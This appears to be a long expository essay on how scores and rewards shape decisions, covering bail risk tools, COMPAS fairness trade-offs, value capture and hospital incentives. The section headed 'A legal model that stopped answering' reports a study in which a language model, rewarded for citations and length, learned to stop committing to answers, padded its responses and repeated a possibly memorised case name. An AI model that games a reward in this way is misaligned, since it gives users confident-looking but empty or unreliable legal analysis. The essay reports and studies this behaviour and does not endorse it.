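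### Final decisions that are wrong

In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine who has won. Other games need an official, a role Hart discussed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Players without a scorer can usually keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in one sense whatever the scorer says it is, but he still has a duty to apply the same rule. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though he has made a mistake.

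Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer decides. The scorer could never be wrong, and the players could only guess what he would say. Hart thought people who define the law as whatever the courts decide were confusing it with this game. A supreme court has the last word, but its judges work under rules that are usually clear enough for others to say a decision was mistaken.

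A program trained to predict verdicts learns the law as if it were whatever courts decide, so a wrongful conviction in its training data counts as much as a sound one. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because the software that recorded its results applied the rules of chess without error. Courts can be wrong about what happened, and a defendant may spend years in prison because of their verdict.

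Hart also pointed out that a scorer's rulings don't become rules for later games. But when a law is unclear, a court has to settle its meaning, and later courts may have to follow that decision. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes an unpublished 1956 essay in which Hart placed this kind of discretion between making an arbitrary choice and applying a fixed rule. Hart thought judges who used it well were still reasoning under constraints. A language model can now produce such reasoning, but someone has to decide whether the reasoning is good before rewarding the model for it.

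### What to reward in a bail decision

Bail seems a more promising task than the verdict. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge may require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out of jail. The decision concerns the future, so prediction is naturally part of it. The judge has few options, and within months the court knows whether a released defendant came back.

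To train a system for this task, someone has to write down the reward. If the reward only subtracted points for each missed court date and new arrest, the system would jail everyone, since people in jail don't miss hearings by fleeing and have little opportunity to commit crimes outside. The reward therefore has to count liberty as well, which means deciding how many points it is worth.

Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point for jailing a defendant until trial and *k* points for a new arrest. Ignoring missed hearings, the best policy under this reward is to jail anyone whose chance of a new arrest if released is above 1/*k*. If *k* is 10, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if *k* is 2, it is 50 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent risk is jailed under the first reward and released under the second, although the prediction is the same. Better data would improve the 20 per cent estimate but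 would not settle what *k* should be, and the defendant's neighbours, employer and children may all disagree about that.

Equal treatment is even harder to include in a score, because it depends on how a decision compares with decisions about other people. The robot with two cloths had a similar problem, because whether it should use the red cloth in the kitchen depended on which one it used in the bathroom. Even a rule that appears equal, such as requiring the same cash bail from two defendants, can easily produce unequal results. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) mentions that a defendant's ability to pay depends on their economic position. The same amount can therefore free one person and keep another in jail.

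According to *Judging facts, judging norms*, courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. The step from prediction to judgment is easy to miss when a single score seems to settle both. A judge who knew for certain that a defendant would miss a hearing would still have to decide whether to jail her, arrange transport or move the date.

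### Arrests and crimes

Nobody observes all the crimes that released defendants commit, so developers usually train their models on new arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains the difficulty using a simple model in which arrests depend on both how people behave and where they live.

Suppose that 20 per cent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent, so a program trained on arrests will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Including defendants' neighbourhoods in the data improves the program's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. Arrests are a poor measure of crime here, just as cost was a poor measure of health need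 when hospitals used it.

*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions instead of arrests. A conviction requires much stronger evidence than an arrest, so the model should be less likely to learn from people whom the police stopped without good reason. The paper acknowledges that this misses undetected crimes and cases that end without a conviction. Using convictions also doesn't remove the effect of patrols. If courts convict 80 per cent of the people arrested in each neighbourhood, arrest rates of 10 and 5 per cent become conviction rates of 8 and 4 per cent, and the first neighbourhood still looks twice as dangerous.

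Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, but the record may not show whether someone fled the state or couldn't get time off work. A judge would have good reason to treat those cases differently.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Without that information, a program can overestimate or underestimate the risk that a defendant won't return.

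Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants, releases the 50 whose families have come to the hearing, and jails the rest. Five of those released later miss a court date. The records don't mention families, so a program trained on them predicts that 10 per cent of young defendants will miss a court date if released. If 20 of the 50 in jail would have missed one, the true rate for the whole group is 25 per cent. But the records would look the same if the judge had jailed people out of prejudice, in which case those in jail might have been no riskier than those released.

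Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, which remains the best-known evidence in favour of algorithms. Which judge hears a case there depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 people and a strict one releases 80, the researchers can let an algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. They know the outcomes for all 90, so they can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Such comparisons showed that the algorithm was better than the strict judges at choosing the additional people to jail.

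Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated wider use of the algorithm and estimated that it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released about half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released missed court.

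These large gains depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, so the comparison between judges is more reliable. It is strong evidence that judges often wrongly predict who will return to court. Judges might also have been pursuing other aims. The researchers checked several, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could do better on these too. They could not check aims that the records don't cover, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. The simulation also assumes that the algorithm's decisions are always followed, whereas most courts that use risk scores leave the decision to a judge.

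### Giving the score to a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that many US courts use. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes how the PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, flags whether a new violent crime is likely, and includes a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the judge received the PSA in only some cases.

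Their first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It didn't seem to change racial differences much. The researchers also calculated that the PSA's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a community placed a very high weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes, so whether the recommendations were good depended on something like the value of *k*.

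The 2024 study tested whether the PSA made the judge more accurate. When the judge requires cash bail, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released on a signature, meaning without a deposit. The score's effect can still be measured because cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without it. Suppose there are 100 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 70 people on a signature, and 15 of them commit new crimes, leaving 55 who don't. With the score, the judge releases 60 on a signature, and 12 of them commit new crimes, leaving 48 who don't. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released on a signature. Nobody knows that number, but the score must have led the judge to require cash from about seven more of them, while preventing about three crimes.

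The researchers found that the PSA didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that following it automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. This result shows that a gain in a simulation may not appear when a real judge receives a score. It doesn't contradict the New York study, because the PSA is a much simpler tool and the trial covered a single county.

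A judge at a hearing might also notice something that the records omit. This is less of a problem in *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on another trial from the same series, in Utah. Judges there use paper files to make the first decision about release, without meeting the defendant. They see the charges, a police statement, whatever criminal history they choose to look up online and, in a random selection of cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained these materials, so they could compare judges and algorithms that had almost the same information.

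A score can also affect richer and poorer defendants differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Adding the estimate reduced the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Checking the accuracy of the estimates could not have revealed this effect, though decisions about imaginary people may not match decisions in court.

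### Why two kinds of equality conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in a Florida county. They found that among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

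The *predictive value* of a high-risk rating is the share of people with that rating who are later rearrested. The *miss rate* is the share of rearrested people who had a low-risk rating. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had a high-risk rating. Suppose the score has the same predictive value and the same miss rate in two groups of 1,200 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
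|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 600 (50%) | 420 (35%) |
| Rearrested and rated high-risk | 390 | 273 |
| Not rearrested but rated high-risk | 260 | 182 |
| Predictive value | 390 of 650 (60%) | 273 of 455 (60%) |
| Miss rate | 210 of 600 (35%) | 147 of 420 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 260 of 600 (43%) | 182 of 780 (23%) |

Someone in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. This follows from the formula

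false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

where *p* is the rearrest rate, *v* the predictive value and *m* the miss rate. If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ, unless the score never makes a false positive or never identifies anyone correctly.

A court could require equal false positive rates, but it would have to accept less reliable high ratings in group B or more missed rearrests in group A. If it let group B's rate rise to 43 per cent, matching group A's, and kept the miss rate at 35 per cent, a high rating in group B would be right only 45 per cent of the time. A judge would have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. Alternatively, the court could lower group A's rate to 23 per cent and keep the predictive value at 60 per cent, but the score would then miss 390 (65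 per cent) of the 600 people in group A whom the police rearrested.

This arithmetic also applies to human judges, since it holds for any method of sorting people into two categories. Which inequality matters more depends on whom one asks. A defendant who would have behaved well has reason to care about false positives, while a judge reading a score needs to know what it means. The rearrest rates also come from police records, so part of the gap between 50 and 35 per cent may reflect where the police patrol. For that reason, a score that met all these conditions could still treat people unfairly.

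### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that such problems are common to a class of systems. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight closely, in areas such as bail, hiring, lending and child protection. Three of their seven objections to these systems concern poor measures, unrepresentative data and unequal errors.

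A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A bail decision can change the outcome being predicted, because demanding more money can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Supporters of prediction sometimes compare it to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A prediction about a defendant also doesn't show what would help, such as a reminder of the court date.

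Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict these outcomes well. They cite a study in which people with little or no knowledge of criminal justice did as well as COMPAS, and a formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS did with 137. A larger database doesn't necessarily help. The PSA's developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 places, but violent reoffending in some of the places that adopted it was less than a tenth as common as in those data. Thresholds based on the original cases would keep too many people in jail in those places.

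The remaining objections are that people can't effectively contest a decision and that some can game the system. Errors in criminal records have produced wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants could not challenge the data. COMPAS also asks whether defendants agree with statements such as "some people must be treated roughly", so a well-advised defendant can give the safer answer, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

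Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk, to show how odd the approach might look if it were new. Accidents fall at first. But families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, teenagers who pass drive more carelessly because they believe they are safe, and those who fail can't find out why.

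Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until their developers have answered all seven objections. Their evidence is strongest for COMPAS and a tool that predicts child maltreatment, where they consider it concrete on six of the seven objections. For a life insurance system, they consider it only partial or circumstantial on all seven. They suggest replacing some systems with simple public rules or, where people compete for something scarce, a partial lottery among those who qualify. They don't recommend lotteries for bail, where people have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

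Placing the burden of proof on developers seems reasonable when the state is taking away someone's liberty. But if an algorithm is rejected, somebody still has to decide what happens to the defendant. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse.

### Human judges use proxies too

Judges, the usual alternative to algorithms, also have to guess. They rely on criminal records, which contain the same arrests as the algorithms' data, and on impressions from a short hearing. They may never learn what happened to the people they released, so they have little chance to correct their mistakes. An algorithm at least applies the same rule to everyone, and outsiders can test it.

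The evidence for statistical rules goes back a century. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in the 1920s. Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The score predicted success on parole slightly better than either of two prison psychiatrists, and predicted failure better than one and as well as the other. Burgess hoped that the score would make parole more liberal and less political.

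The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed more such comparisons in 1954 and concluded that statistical predictions were never worse than expert judgment. Later reviews mostly support him. In one review of 136 comparisons, statistical or other mechanical methods were clearly better than experts in 46 per cent, about equal in 48 per cent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent.

Recht thinks Meehl was right but calls the contest a "rigged game" because the scoring method almost guarantees the result. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 20 of them will miss court. A forecaster gives each a probability *p* and receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the defendant misses court and *p*² if not. Saying 0.2 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.16, the lowest possible if everyone gets the same forecast. A judge who says 0.1 for half and 0.3 for the other half, based on a worthless hunch,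 averages 0.17. Varying the forecast helps only if the judge knows something the records don't show.

Meehl agreed that people sometimes spot exceptions that a statistical prediction misses. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person who noticed the leg wouldn't base a prediction only on past Fridays. Meehl argued that we should still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted an exception. This seems fair, since a judge who always feels sure that the defendant is an exception may often be wrong.

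Meehl's conclusion applies only to predictions with a few possible outcomes, where the rule and the expert have the same data and people accept the average score as the test. Even then, developers can build a rule badly or fail to update it, which may explain how a risk score could do worse than a judge in Dane County. Judges often consider benefits that no such score includes, which is Recht's main concern, but discretion also lets them act on prejudice without anyone noticing. Researchers usually discover such prejudice by comparing averages. The evidence gives courts good reason to stop trusting judges' unaided predictions, but much less reason to let a prediction determine the decision, because defendants, victims and judges haven't agreed on a score for the decision itself.

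### A legal model that stopped answering

Newer AI systems write legal analysis instead of calculating a risk, but their developers still have to choose what to reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a deliberately superficial reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, on yes-or-no legal questions, for example about hearsay or a court's jurisdiction, and instructed it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward increased with the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response, and citations had the most weight. It didn't depend on whether the response gave the correct answer, or any answer at all.

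Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions from the same 16 tasks. Before training, it had given properly formatted answers to 288 of them and got 160 right, or half of the total, which is no better than guessing. After training, it answered only about 35 and got 23 right, or 7 per cent of the total. Its average response had grown from 107 to 193 words and contained more citations and jargon.

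When the trained model did answer, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before training. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 79 per cent. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's legal ability improved, declined or stayed the same.

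The researchers call this the "Saul Goodman effect", after the smooth-talking lawyer in the television series *Better Call Saul*. They prove that, under a reward like theirs, never answering scores at least as well as answering in the same style. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the length limit may have cut off its responses before the answer, which had to come last. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, or word fragments, and averaged 250 in the second half of training. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit. In either case, the model earned more reward for filling the space than for leaving room for an answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell which happened, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

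The study covers one small model, trained once, and a developer would be unlikely to use such a crude reward on purpose. The citations are a more practical worry because a client might well take them as a sign of quality. On the smaller set of questions, the researchers' software extracted 12 case names, and all of them passed an automatic check of their form. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and the researchers suspect that the model was repeating a memorised pattern. A reader would have to look up a case to find out whether it exists and whether it supports the argument.

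Sahoo and Shenk suggest several fixes, such as putting the answer first, penalising responses that don't contain one, and adding a reward for correct answers. They could reward correct answers because every question had an agreed answer. A developer could not do the same for an appeal that depends on the meaning of an unclear law, or for the question of whether a particular defendant should have been released.

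## How scores change the people who work under them

Training changed Sahoo and Shenk's legal model until its answers scored well on the reward. Scores also change people, including the doctors and judges who use AI systems. A chess piece moves the same way however the players keep score, but a doctor who knows what her hospital measures may treat patients differently, and over time may come to care about different things.

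### Aims that players can drop

In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes *disposable ends*, which are aims that people take up for a while and can give up without damage to anything they value. In his example, a group of friends opens a new board game and learns that whoever collects the most green cardboard tokens wins. None of them wanted green tokens before, but they compete hard for them for two hours, then put them away and lose interest.

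The players' *aim* is to have the most tokens. Their *purpose*, the reason they are playing, may be to enjoy an evening together. An *achievement player* wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, as a professional poker player does. A *striving player* adopts the wish to win for the sake of the struggle. Suits's lusory attitude explains why players accept inconvenient rules, and Nguyen thinks striving players adopt even the wish to win with the same attitude.

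Nguyen's evidence that such players exist comes partly from his racquetball games with his wife. They are evenly matched, and he tries hard to beat her. But if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might sensibly refuse, because the games would become one-sided. An achievement player would not have that reason to refuse. Nguyen also describes a party game in which everyone wears a paper bag on their head and tries to pull off other people's bags. The last person still wearing one wins, and the best part is watching the winner stumble around looking for opponents who have already left the game. The game is funny only if people try to win, but hardly anyone plays it for the victory.

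Striving players have to forget why they are playing while the game lasts. A friend's ten-year-old son enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father money to postpone the end. This made sense if the purpose was fun, but it spoiled the contest that was supposed to provide the fun.

Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that players separate a game's aims from their other aims so neatly. In her experience, even good players keep thinking about their friendships during a game, and striving players often slip into simply wanting to win. She dislikes Monopoly because playing it shows her that she can enjoy being ruthless. This seems true of many people, and it makes Nguyen's later worry more serious. If people can't always drop an aim when only a board game is at stake, they will find it harder when their pay depends on the score.

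High stakes can also spoil an activity without changing anyone's values. Currie (2021), in *Misaligned education*, imagines a rich host offering a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the paper-bag game. The guests would still play and want to have fun, but few could enjoy the absurdity with a fortune at stake. Currie suspects that students write cautious essays for a similar reason, since a bad mark could keep them from getting a job. Currie admits this is a hunch based on teaching experience, but it would explain how a score can distort people's work even when they know its limits.

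### How value capture happens

A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. His paper *Value Capture* (2024) defines the process in three steps:

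1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out.
2. They enter a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, such as a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of their life.

The third step excludes most ordinary uses of numbers. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily step count, then drop the target after a few months if she doesn't feel any better. She is still judging the target by her richer idea of health, so Nguyen doesn't count this as value capture. But people who consciously choose to let a number replace their richer values are captured too, because his definition doesn't depend on consent.

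Capture can be hard to notice in oneself. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people still describe their values as before but apply them differently. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge her articles by their citation counts and choose her next topic accordingly.

Scores are attractive partly because they bring some of the pleasures of a game into ordinary life. People know what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it, and they can easily explain themselves to others who use the same score. A score can have this appeal even when no money is involved. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report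 and worked hard to climb the ranking, though no reward depended on it.

Nguyen's main objection is that borrowed values fit people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He noticed how this aim was affecting him and began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them delicately instead, and he came home happy. People can't adjust an institution's measure like this, because it is useful to the institution only if everyone applies it the same way.

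The *hide*, an old English unit of land, illustrates the difference. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. It measured something that mattered to farmers, but only people who knew the area could say how large a hide was. A distant official could work more easily with acres, which are the same size everywhere but don't measure how much the land can grow.

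Games simplify values too, but players can stop. According to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), a report of a talk about his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen thinks the main difference is choice. People choose to play a game, and afterwards they can ask whether it was worth the effort. An institution's score may be compulsory and follow them everywhere, so they never get that chance to reflect. Nguyen says this happened to him as a young philosopher, when he spent his energy climbing lists of prestigious journals and departments. "I stopped chasing the questions I care about," he writes, in a passage that Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) quotes. He nearly left the profession before he started writing about games.

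### How value capture differs from Goodhart's law

Nguyen's main case study is the *US News & World Report* ranking of US law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder investigated. Before the ranking, some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to work out which they wanted. The ranking formula relies heavily on the entering students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions and tried to improve the figures used in the formula.

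Nguyen points out that the ranking affected deans and applicants differently. A dean might still have believed in serving the neighbourhood and chased the ranking only to keep the school open. This is close to Goodhart's law, since under pressure the ranking became a worse guide to what a school was good for, while the dean's aim stayed the same. Many applicants, by contrast, seemed to want the highest-ranked school because it was ranked highest. Their aim had changed, or they had adopted the ranking before forming an aim of their own.

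Either problem can occur without the other. A step count might still track someone's fitness perfectly after she has stopped caring about fitness and cares only about steps. In *CoastRunners*, the score was a bad guide to racing, but the program had no earlier wish to win races that the score could have replaced. The difference also affects the remedy, because a dean with intact values would welcome a better formula, while an applicant whose values have been captured by the old formula may see nothing wrong with it.

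It is harder to tell whether real people care about a score itself or are responding to the incentives attached to it. Espeland and Sauder studied what applicants wrote in online discussions, and someone who writes only about rankings may be thinking of employers, who also read the rankings. Nguyen accepts that some applicants were merely responding to incentives, but reports Espeland and Sauder's view that most cared about the ranks directly.

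### Ridge's defence of value capture

The philosopher Michael Ridge argues that value capture can be good for the person captured. *The Value of Value Capture* (2021) responds to an earlier book by Nguyen and distinguishes two ways values can be wrong. They can be inaccurate, or they can make a person's life go worse. The two usually go together, as when someone gives up the gym to collect more steps, but Ridge thinks one can occur without the other.

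His example is a woman who enjoys wine and would ideally drink in moderation, but has a high risk of alcoholism. One glass adds almost nothing to that risk, so on any given evening the pleasure seems worth it. If she reasons like this every evening, she may lose her job and her family. She would do better to believe that a drink is never worth the risk. That belief is too simple, and on some evenings false, but it protects her. Smoking is similar, since one cigarette hardly changes anyone's chance of cancer. This reasoning harms her only if the harm from drinking grows faster than the pleasure as the drinks add up, which is plausible because each drink may make the next harder to refuse.

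People can't easily make themselves believe something they have reason to doubt, and Ridge thinks a score can help. One app for people giving up alcohol counts their sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. Someone who comes to care about the count for its own sake is value-captured, but she may be safer as a result, because if she kept asking whether the count still served her deeper values, as Nguyen recommends, she might talk herself into a drink.

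Ridge's argument succeeds as an exception, and Nguyen allows for it in his later paper, where he writes that he doesn't think value capture is always wrong. A particular app still may not help. Ridge mentions evidence that people who believe one drink will ruin them may binge after a single lapse, because they think all is lost. The argument also gives little support to scores at work, because the drinker chooses the app and its simple rule protects her from a danger to herself. Ridge says he finds such techniques much more promising outside the workplace.

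### Why institutions need shared measures

A hospital can't avoid the problem by giving up measurement. According to the Tanner Humanities Center's report, Nguyen accepts that institutions often need measures to treat people fairly, expose discrimination and prevent corruption. Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, needed the hospital's comparable records of everyone's costs and illnesses to show that software was passing over sick Black patients. If each doctor had described each patient's needs in her own terms, the records might have been richer, but the bias would have been much harder to prove.

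Outsiders also need measures they can understand, but experts may then work to meet those measures instead of using their judgment. Prospect reports Nguyen's conclusion that transparency and trust trade off. If the public can't check what doctors do, it has to trust bad doctors as well as good ones.

Targets can crowd out people's other values even when those people helped to set them, which Nguyen calls *value swamping*. He describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how humanities teachers at his university agreed on targets to defend their departments: 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of color. He would also have liked to hire more creative people, but they didn't make that a target because nobody could track creativity over the years. He proposes using common targets where large-scale cooperation matters most, as in vaccination or cutting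 carbon emissions, and leaving other values to smaller groups and individuals.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. Hospital care, for example, needs common standards so that patients can expect competent treatment anywhere, and it also needs attention to what a particular patient wants.

### When better software leaves the outcome unchanged

Incentives can defeat a new system even when staff haven't been captured by a score. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) uses a game in the economists' sense to explain why AI tools that save time on particular tasks may not improve a hospital as a whole. In the model, each ward decides whether to declare its free beds. Declaring a bed helps patients move through the hospital, but it brings the ward new admissions, with more work and risk. Each ward's payoff is its share of the benefit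 from better patient flow, minus the extra work and risk it takes on.

Suppose a ward loses 6 points for declaring its beds and 2 for hiding them. If every ward declares, each also gains 10 points from the better flow and ends up with 4, whereas if every ward hides, each ends up with −2. But one ward's choice hardly affects the flow, so a ward is 4 points better off hiding whatever the others do. Every ward therefore hides its beds, and none has a reason to change on its own. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

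Ercole considers three kinds of AI tool:

- *Effort-reducing* tools, such as software that drafts discharge summaries, make work quicker. If one saves a ward a point whichever choice it makes, hiding is still 4 points better.
- *Observability* tools, such as forecasts of when patients will leave, make hidden beds easier to spot. If managers notice half of them, the penalty has to exceed 8 points before declaring pays. If staff learn to hide beds better and managers notice only a quarter, it has to exceed 16.
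- *Mechanism-level* tools change who bears the cost. The hospital might commit in advance to sending extra staff to any ward that declares a bed. If this cuts the cost of declaring from 6 points to 1, declaring becomes the better choice.

Ercole concludes that only the last kind can reliably change what staff do. The model's inequalities are less strict than that, because an effort-reducing tool would also work if it saved enough effort on declaring beds in particular. Software that took over most of the paperwork for new admissions might do so. The model also contains no data, so it can't show that incentives explain why hospitals have seen limited gains. Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Still, the model shows how a program could write perfect discharge summaries while patients kept waiting for beds that wards had not declared, which a test of the software alone would miss.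 Ercole adds that mechanism-level tools are not yet common in healthcare, and that they are defined by the hospital's commitment rather than the technology.

### A trial that raised a sepsis score

A randomised trial in San Diego shows what can happen when AI makes it easy to score doctors' work. The score was SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care that Medicare, the US public insurance programme, requires hospitals to report. It has 63 steps and covers tasks such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics and fluids on time. Unlike the AI Clinician, it does not prescribe doses for each patient. Medicare recently added SEP-1 to a scheme that pays hospitals for good scores. Normally, reviewers check only 20 cases a month across the health system, and doctors hear about them three or four months later.

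*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a small language model from Meta checked every eligible case when the patient was discharged. The trial randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to receive quick feedback on all their cases or to continue with the usual system. Doctors in the feedback group who met the measure got a congratulatory email. Those who didn't got a summary of what had gone wrong and how to improve their care or documentation, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. Human experts reviewed each case and agreed with the model 92 per cent of the time.

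| | Usual feedback (121 patients) | Prompt feedback (180 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Care met the SEP-1 measure | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Failed the fluid requirement | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Received the full fluid dose, among those assessed for it | 66.7% | 74.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Died within 30 days | 10.7% | 13.9% |

The feedback raised compliance by about 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 23.4. Most of the gain came from the fluid requirement. The standard dose is 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for an average adult, but a doctor can give less and still pass by recording a good reason, such as heart failure. The difference in how many patients received the full dose was small enough to be due to chance, so much of the improvement may have come from doctors recording reasons for smaller doses.

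That isn't necessarily gaming. A doctor who rightly gave less fluid to a patient with a weak heart but forgot to record why would have failed the measure. If the email reminded her to record the reason next time, her score would be more accurate, though the treatment would be the same. The result is also compatible with Ercole's model, in which making behaviour visible works if the change asked of staff is a small burden. Writing one more sentence is much less of a burden for a doctor than taking another admission is for a ward.

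The researchers found no significant difference in deaths or intensive-care admissions, but the trial was far too small to settle the matter. Its results are consistent with odds of death anywhere from about a third lower to nearly three times as high. The groups may also have differed from the start. A physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service noted that doctors knew which group they were in, and that this could have influenced which patients they took on. Boussina and colleagues attribute the unequal numbers of patients to shift patterns and departures.

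Even a large trial might find no effect on survival, because the measure may be a poor proxy for it. Boussina and colleagues cite a review that found no good evidence linking compliance with SEP-1 to fewer deaths. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes another study, in which patients whose care failed the measure tended to be older and have more complicated illnesses. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality.

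In Healthcare Innovation's *UCSD Researchers*, the trial's researchers compare their feedback to that in professional sport, where players see their statistics almost at once. The comparison works for the speed of the feedback. But a doctor who sees her SEP-1 score rise doesn't yet know whether more of her patients will live, while a footballer who scores more goals knows she has helped her team, because goals decide the match.
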